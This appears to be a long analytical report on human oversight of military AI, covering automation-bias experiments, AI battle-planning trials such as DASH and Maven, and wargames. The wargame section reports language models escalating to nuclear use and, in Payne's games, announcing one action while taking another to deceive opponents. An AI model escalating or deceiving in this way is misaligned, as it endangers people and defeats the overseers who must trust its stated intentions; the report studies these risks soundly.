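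In published field trials, the number of uncrewed systems controlled by each operator or control vehicle varies widely. In a July 2024 Army exercise, a platoon used two control vehicles to run four robots and concluded that it needed a third control vehicle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. In an air combat training event, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft, as Hodges reports in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* describes one operator controlling 28 networked drones over Utah as they searched for simulated enemy positions.

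These numbers are not really comparable, because an operator can give a swarm one order and accept the loss of a few drones, while an armed ground vehicle stuck in a ditch needs individual help. Neglect time also depends on the situation. If an enemy attack means that each truck needs help after 3 minutes instead of 10, the fan-out falls from 6 to 2.5, and an operator who had a comfortable workload now has more than twice as many trucks as the formula allows. A force that assigns operators based on figures from a quiet day will have too few when fighting starts.

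### Calling a play

One way to reduce interaction time is to shorten orders. In a delegation interface, the operator calls a "play", a named manoeuvre like those in American football, and the machines fill in the details. For example, an operator who calls "resupply the outpost" might specify the number of trucks and the deadline and leave the software to plan the route, spacing and speed. The operator can also add constraints, such as forbidding a particular bridge. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out this approach in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The approach lies between manual control, where a person sets every waypoint, and full automation, where the person can only start or stop the machine.

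Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple delegation interface in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of equal size. In the first of three experiments, the interface helped them win more often and finish faster when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did better when they could choose freely between automated plays and manual waypoints than when they had only one of the two, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

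The third experiment compared flexible interfaces with more restricted ones. Flexibility helped people who supervised four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight. A likely reason is that deciding how to give an order also takes time. An operator with four robots has time to consider whether a play suits the situation or a robot needs steering by hand, but with eight, the next robot needs attention before the operator has decided. Delegation therefore raises the number of units one person can run but does not remove the limit, and the freedom to intervene in detail helps less as the number grows.

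The game had simple rules and an obvious goal, so its designers could prepare plays that covered most of what might happen. War is less predictable, and a play that doesn't quite fit the situation can fail, just as a robot's ready-made skill for opening doors can fail when a door sticks.

In August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated software that lets soldiers direct air and ground teams with natural-language commands and interprets what the operator intends, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. This is more flexible than a fixed list of plays because the operator can ask for something that no designer wrote down. But it is harder for the operator to see which details the machine has filled in, because a spoken order lacks a play's known set of blanks. An interface could display the software's choices, but reading them would take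 a few seconds per order, which again adds to interaction time.

### Automation bias in aircraft identification

Supervision is useful only if the supervisor can recognise a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

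Relying too much or too little on automation can kill people. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are a common example of excessive reliance. As an example of too little, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

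*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

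In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, people received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those in between, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. On their reading, complete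 beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people who know it well are more selective.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence for the high end of the curve is thin. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, while the 16 percent figure applies near 0.9. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Background also explained very little of the variation in who switched. Switching does not always show bias, because a person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well.

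Many respondents also had good reason to want help. On average they got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. People who got every round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right. This seems sensible, because someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by following an algorithm.

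### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where all the features needed for a correct answer were visible, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

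These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the advice is wrong, the statistical model predicts that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it. The model adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. The adjustment for practice scores matters because the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public. The gap remains after these adjustments, although the uncertainty is considerable.

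Cadets were also more sensitive than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which is what a commander would want from someone who supervises machines of varying quality. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public's rate barely differed between the two.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of trials against 45.1 percent. It concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias, but the trial counts make this doubtful. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so it must include nearly every such trial, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet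 who was already right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it. If cadets did as well in these rounds as they had in practice, such cases would account for about 200 of the 229 recorded rejections. Real aversion was probably much rarer than the study reports.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but they do not claim to have proved it. The academy also selects its students, and cadets who chose a military career may take a task about enemy aircraft more seriously. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a familiar tool. Only 44.6 percent of invited cadets completed the survey. Randomly assigning cadets to receive the training or not would separate the effect of training from that of selection.

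Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thinks it shows what training could achieve. The cadets were under 23 on average. Experienced sergeants or colonels could be more cautious with a machine's advice, or more confident in their own first impressions.

The experiments may also underestimate automation bias in the field, because the advice they gave was wrong about half the time. A fielded system would be wrong much less often, which can make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An operator who has seen 2,000 correct identifications has little reason to inspect the next one closely, and an experiment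 with ten rounds cannot reproduce that experience. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because people could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

### Whether explanations help a supervisor

If people trust machines too much or too little, an obvious remedy is to have the machine explain its outputs. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at night. A supervisor who always assumes 85 percent trusts the drone too little by day and far too much at night. An explanation helps if it lets the supervisor tell when the drone is more or less reliable.

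In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues had people use a simulated control station to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants made better choices when the agent showed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

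In a non-military study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations of its answers did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

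The difference probably lies in what the participants could check. Mercado's participants had information that the agent lacked, so its reasons let them see what it had left out. Bansal's participants had only the same text as the AI, and a fluent argument can be as persuasive for a wrong answer as for a right one. An explanation such as "shortest road, assuming that the bridge is open" helps a supervisor who has just heard that the bridge is down, but does little for one who has no other source of information about the bridge.

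In research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective interface designs for explaining a system's output prompt people to think critically about it and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Explanations also cannot make up for poor performance. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study by the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even if it had shown its reasoning. An older meta-analysis, cited by Hepworth and colleagues in *Meaningful human command*, similarly found that a robot's performance and other attributes influence trust more than the characteristics of the person or the surroundings do.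 Losing confidence after a mistake is reasonable, but it becomes a problem if a supervisor continues to distrust the robot after engineers have fixed the fault.

Explanations may take up supervisors' time and make a model less accurate. If reading the reasons adds 30 seconds to a 2-minute interaction, the fan-out in the earlier example falls from 6 trucks to 5. Accuracy may suffer because a model simple enough for people to follow may perform worse than an opaque one. However, some simple models do as well as complicated ones, and some explanation methods can be added to an opaque model afterwards, though those explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

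Whether an accuracy cost is worth paying depends on how many errors the supervisor catches. Take a choice between two answers, so that overruling a wrong answer gives the right one. An opaque system is right 94 percent of the time. Its supervisor catches 20 percent of its errors and mistakenly overrules 2 percent of its correct answers. Together they are right in

0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 93.3 percent

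of cases. An explainable system is right only 90 percent of the time, but its reasons help the supervisor catch 60 percent of its errors, with the same 2 percent of mistaken overrulings. The result is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 94.2 percent.

In this invented example, the less accurate machine, which explains its decisions, performs better with a supervisor than the opaque one does. If the explanations raised the share of errors caught to only 40 percent, the team's accuracy would be 92.2 percent and the opaque system would be the better choice. A buyer should therefore measure how accurate the supervisor and machine are together. Asking operators whether they like the explanations, or whether they trust the machine more, would not reveal which system to buy. With a supervisor, the opaque system also scores slightly below the 94 percent it would achieve alone, so adding a person does not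 necessarily reduce errors.

### Fear, fatigue and an active enemy

In a review of the Army Research Laboratory's work, the National Academies note that people in studies of human-machine interaction behave differently depending on whether they perceive risk. A cadet loses nothing by misidentifying an aircraft in a survey, but in combat the same mistake could kill a friendly crew, and hesitating could kill the operator. It is hard to predict how this danger would change people's reliance on a machine. Fear might lead some to accept the first answer on the screen, and others to ignore the screen and trust their own impression, as the Vincennes crew did.

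Fatigue is easier to study because researchers can keep volunteers awake, but short experiments leave it out. The median cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes. A supervisor on a night shift might watch six trucks for eight nearly uneventful hours, then have to deal with three of them at once. The two-week Army simulation is a better guide to sustained work, though it too lacked much of what tires soldiers in the field. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes scouts who flew drones in the Mojave Desert that July. The lessons concerned the equipment's weight and reliability and the oppressive conditions, as well as what the equipment could do.

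Simulators often simplify the team too. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), an experiment on a decision aid that uses eye-tracking, the participant acts as a mission commander protecting a convoy with three semi-autonomous drones, and software simulates the three drone operators. This lets researchers give every participant the same mission, but it leaves out colleagues who misunderstand or dispute orders. The Army is paying for direct comparisons between simulated and physical settings, including *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026).

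An enemy would also try to exploit the supervisor's limits. Fan-out calculations usually treat calls for help as random, but an enemy who understands the system can cause many at once by jamming several vehicles just before an attack. The enemy can also stage harmless events that set off alarms until operators start to dismiss them. The people who played the enemy in the Army's simulation could have tried such tactics, but they had only two weeks to learn the formation's habits.

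Field trials with live ammunition restore some of the danger. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, crews used crewed vehicles together with armed robotic ones in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers assessed the crews' trust. A soldier near an armed robot has a strong personal reason to care whether it works. But the targets do not shoot back, and the crews know roughly when the firing will start and stop.

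## Trials of AI planning aids, and wargames on escalation

Before anyone can supervise an autonomous unit, someone has to decide where to send it. Military staffs increasingly use software to help with that decision. The software links the campaign plan to the units that carry it out. It combines reports from sensors and people into one picture, proposes courses of action, and checks them against the commander's intent and limits. After a commander chooses a course of action, the software sends tasks to the units and tracks the results.

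Suppose a missile damages an air base while 12 of its fighters are in the air. The software lists the other bases within range and removes those whose runways are too short, which leaves two. The nearer base could have the fighters ready again in two hours, and the farther one in four. But the nearer base holds the fuel that tanker aircraft need for tomorrow's part of the campaign. If the software ranks bases only by time, it will recommend the nearer one, which makes tactical sense but uses up fuel the campaign depends on. Like the planners inside vehicles, this software can account for the longer-term plan only if somebody has built that plan into its goals and limits.

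### When advice becomes a decision

A system that only advises leaves the choice of base to a person, while one with delegated authority may redirect the fighters itself. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. An officer with ten minutes, a map and two colleagues to consult can treat the recommendation as one opinion among several. But if the officer has 20 seconds and a screen that already shows the nearer base above an "approve" button, automation bias makes a quick approval likely, so the software in effect chooses the base, though the officer remains responsible.

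A commander can't tell from approval records how carefully officers check the software's recommendations. Officers who accept 98 percent of them may be checking excellent software carefully, or they may not be checking at all. The commander could test this by planting known errors in the recommendations during exercises. If officers stop 18 of 20 bad plans, their approval is a real safeguard. If they stop only 3, the commander has unintentionally delegated the decision to the software and should limit it as strictly as a machine that acts alone.

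### From COA-GPT to the DASH experiments

In *COA-GPT*, an early test of language models as planners, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory gave a model excerpts from military doctrine and a description of the mission in text and images. The model returned courses of action for a commander to review. They tested these plans in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies, and compared the results with those of an expert human and of programs that had learned by trial and error. The language model wrote workable plans within seconds, but its side suffered more casualties than the learning programs did. A commander might well reject a plan for that reason, even if it achieved its objective.

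The US Air Force has since run larger trials with military staff, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025, each covering a small part of command, which the Air Force divides into 52 choices. Programmers had about two weeks to build their tools, often sitting beside the battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons during an operation. A researcher on the project told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first trial, in June.

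The second trial, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. According to Henley's article for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built software tools, and the organisers compared crews using them with crews working alone.

Reports of the speed-up vary widely. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or 400 times as many plans per minute. But DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The two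 figures probably measure different things. A commander who needs only one good plan gains little from the other nine, and someone still has to check the plan.

Checking the tools' solutions could easily take longer than planning by hand did. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the staff took to write three plans by hand. In practice, officers would look at the top of the list. The tools ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation, so the quality of that ranking matters far more than the number of options. The published results don't include how often the top-ranked option was valid.

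According to Henley, the AI tools in the second trial were about as accurate as human staff. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told Breaking Defense that some AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and it takes an expert to notice them.

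### Why 97 percent is hard to interpret

The third DASH, in September 2025, required whole courses of action instead of single weapon choices. Staff from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour to work on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled, drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

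This compares the best of seven tools with the human staff as a whole, which favours the machines. If all seven tools were equally good, with 80 percent of their plans valid, and judges marked 20 plans from each, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one tool scored 95 percent or higher by luck. The Air Force has not published a figure for the average tool, which would be more useful to a buyer who doesn't yet know which tool will perform best.

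Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company with the best tool reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. There is unlikely to be time for this preparation during a battle.

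Because the simulation was limited, weather affected the trial only when organisers announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield. The result is therefore little evidence that developers had solved the sensor and weather problem from two months earlier. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). This is encouraging, but he judged none of the tools ready for operational use.

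Air Force staff normally work on familiar problems with systems they know, so the 48 percent does not show that half of their real plans fail. But the tools seem to have an advantage when there is a lot of new information and little time. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

Writing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did every step and each had a 97 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole plan would be right

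0.97¹³ = 67 percent

of the time. A person who checks the intermediate results can do much better than this, but only by giving up some of the time saved.

In May 2026 the Air Force tested a shorter chain of three tools from different companies, which identified objects of interest, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and wrote courses of action. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. One battle manager, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, said that the team had needed nearly an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. That is one person's impression, and Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way.

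ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported in September 2026 that a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in the most recent sprint. The reported findings concern teamwork and a faster way of buying software, so they do little to show whether the plans have become more reliable.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven, a planning aid already in wide use, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The company Palantir has since developed it into a platform for intelligence, planning and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user orders a strike with it. Image-recognition software draws a box around a possible target. The user selects the target, and the system lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by time,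 distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

This is decision support by the definitions used so far, because a person orders each strike. Palantir also says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of a public demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran (*DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

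The war does show how much work the system can speed up. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the total had passed 13,000 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He also said that the time needed for targeting had fallen "from days into seconds", and the time needed to coordinate it across the Middle East from weeks to hours. The first figure presumably covers a single step, and the second the whole process, including the work people do.

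A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Two people sharing the approvals would each have had less than three minutes per target, and 20 people would each have had almost half an hour. Staff had probably studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. Without knowing how many people checked the targets, and when, outsiders can't tell whether the approvals were careful or routine.

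The number of strikes also does not measure accuracy. If 1 percent of 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would have been mistaken. NDTV reports that the Pentagon has announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base. Investigators would have to establish whether Maven played any part in that strike.

Earlier evidence comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The saving in staff is probably overstated, because exercises lack the confusion of a real invasion, but it is still remarkable.

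Fast targeting can also leave too few missiles for the next month of a campaign, even if each strike is a good use of one. This is the problem of the tankers' fuel on a much larger scale. Stanley said in September that the war had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon is now adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven, which should help if planners use the data to limit what the software recommends.

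Use of Maven is still spreading. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026, as Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In October the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, after about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

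### The Pentagon's network of AI agents

With Maven, a user generally starts by choosing something on the screen. The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, and its software agents instead look for developments without waiting for a request. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and three regional commands are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses as military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

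The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description its role is advisory, but an agent that monitors thousands of reports still has to choose which ones a commander sees. Suppose it raises five developments in an hour and leaves out a sixth, a sign that the enemy is withdrawing. The commander may judge all five correctly and still order an attack that the sixth would have shown to be unnecessary. Testers would therefore need to examine what the agents left out as well as what they recommended. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing but has not released results.

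Outside experts disagree about how reliable the agents will be. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites the argument of Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that a language model can do only limited computing for each word it produces and so must fail at sufficiently complex tasks. The argument is weak against agents because they can work through a problem in many steps or pass it to ordinary planning software.

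Keeping track of the agents looks like a more serious problem. By May, Pentagon staff had deployed over 60,000 agents on a separate, general-purpose AI platform, according to Stanley. A defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Washington Technology that monitoring every agent's performance was a major challenge. The outlet adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If one agent summarises reports and another plans from the summaries, an officer who approves the plan may not know where a mistake began.

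People's role could also change. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, NDTV reports. Officers would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

### RAND's game with thinking machines

Faster planning and faster machines might win more engagements, but they might also turn a local clash into a wider war before political leaders can react. Researchers cannot test this risk directly, so they use wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides in an invented crisis.

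*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its Asian allies in a near-future crisis. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and the players could set how much freedom these had. Some players signalled that they were serious by giving the machines more freedom. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

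The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Sending a ship with 300 sailors aboard signals commitment, because their government would find an attack on it very hard to ignore. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. If an enemy aircraft turns away, for example, a program that tracks only its position may treat this as preparation for another attack.

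These findings come from a single game, so they show one way such escalation could happen but not how often it would. A commander who widens a machine's authority as a signal to the enemy also changes what the machine will do next, and the enemy sees the machine's action without knowing how the commander set its limits.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play the same crisis many times, which solves the problem of small samples but creates other problems. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of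 model and starting situation (a calm one, an invasion or a cyberattack).

All five models escalated, even from the calm start, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. The least predictable model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. A model's training therefore seems to matter a good deal, and results for one model may not apply to another.

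In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and they could be more aggressive. When the researchers told a model that all its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, its choices hardly changed. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players, because the outcome of a real crisis may depend on who makes the decisions.

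A newer simulation used much more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its next action and then chose its actual one, which could be different, from a ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose to give in, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a known deadline.

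The effect of deadlines matters for planning aids too. A staff that asks for a plan "before 0600" sets a time limit and may not realize that this could lead the software to recommend more force. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested and may behave differently.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a 2026 design for planning software, treats crisis simulations as evidence that language models can produce strategic responses and evaluate escalation. Payne's results partly support this, since his models anticipated their opponents and tried to deceive them. But a model that evaluates escalation well may still escalate, so a buyer has to test its tendency to escalate separately from its skill.

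### What a wargame can establish

Game designers influence the result through the choices they offer. If a menu of 27 actions includes a nuclear strike, a model may treat it like any other move, while a real president would face advisers, allies and the certainty of mass death. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), players describe their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, but a person or another model then has to judge what each move achieves.

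Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 percent to nearly 100 percent. A thousand more games would narrow that range, but the rate would still apply only to those models under those rules. It would not estimate the chance of nuclear war, because no government has put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons with those instructions.

A wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible under its rules and expose unnoticed assumptions. It is more informative when researchers change one feature and keep the rest the same. Erik Lin-Greenberg did this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), in which national security professionals faced a crisis where an enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players responded with more restraint when the lost aircraft was a drone.

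### How autonomy could slow a conflict

Lin-Greenberg's result supports those who think uncrewed systems can limit escalation. When a machine is lost, leaders have no dead crew to avenge or captured pilot to rescue. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. This is weak evidence about autonomous systems, because it is a single case and people were flying the drone remotely. RAND's game also suggests a drawback. If leaders are less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine, an enemy has less reason to fear attacking it.

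Fast planning could also give people more time to think. If a staff has 20 minutes to respond and needs 16 to write three plans, it has 4 minutes left to discuss the plans. Software that produces them in eight seconds leaves almost all 20 minutes for discussion. The benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to act sooner, and the Pentagon heavily emphasizes speed when describing its new tools.

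The rules that people give the machines may matter more than how fast the machines are. Suppose, with invented figures, that two sides' machines answer every attack with one 20 percent larger. After ten replies the attacks are

1.2¹⁰ = 6.2

times the size of the first. At 30 seconds per reply this takes five minutes, while staffs that need 16 minutes for each reply would take more than two and a half hours, long enough for somebody to make a telephone call. But if one side's machines instead answer with attacks 20 percent smaller, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the exchange slowly dies down. A limit can work as well. If machines must ask a person before sending any reply more than twice the size of the first attack, the original exchange stops at the fourth reply.

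A machine will keep to such a rule when a frightened or angry crew might not. This advantage depends on the machine measuring each attack correctly. If its sensors measure an attack as twice its actual size, a reply meant to be 20 percent smaller than the attack will be 60 percent larger. The enemy could also work out that every reply will be weaker than the attack that prompted it, and keep attacking while losing little until a person changes the rule.

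## Autonomous functions in war: air defence and Ukraine

Air defence crews have worked for decades with machines that assess and respond to attacks faster than people can deliberate. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how much control these crews retain, lists 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have used. Some of the worst mistakes involving these systems are unusually well documented, because official investigators could interview the crews and study wreckage or computer records. Ukraine's armed forces now use automated functions on a much larger scale, but outsiders have far less evidence about them.

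### How a battery divides the work

An air defence battery's radars detect an object, and software calculates the object's speed and path and compares them with stored criteria. If there are several threats, the software ranks them. Then the launchers fire. In manual mode an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode the system fires within set limits unless someone stops it, so the operator has only what the study calls a "time-restricted veto".

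The American Patriot system has both modes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic one to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

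### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which established this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
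2. The symbol for such a missile appeared on the crew's screen, heading straight for them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide, under rules that let them fire in self-defence.
5. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

Most of these steps went wrong because of earlier decisions. Engineers had written very broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach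 headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the crew was working apart from its battalion. This is autonomy in the human sense, and people did decide to launch. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised against generic threats rather than false alarms. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had held fire, but holding fire might have killed them if the missile had been real. Whoever wrote the criteria influenced the outcome at least as much as the crew did, as with the confidence threshold in a "weapons tight" order.

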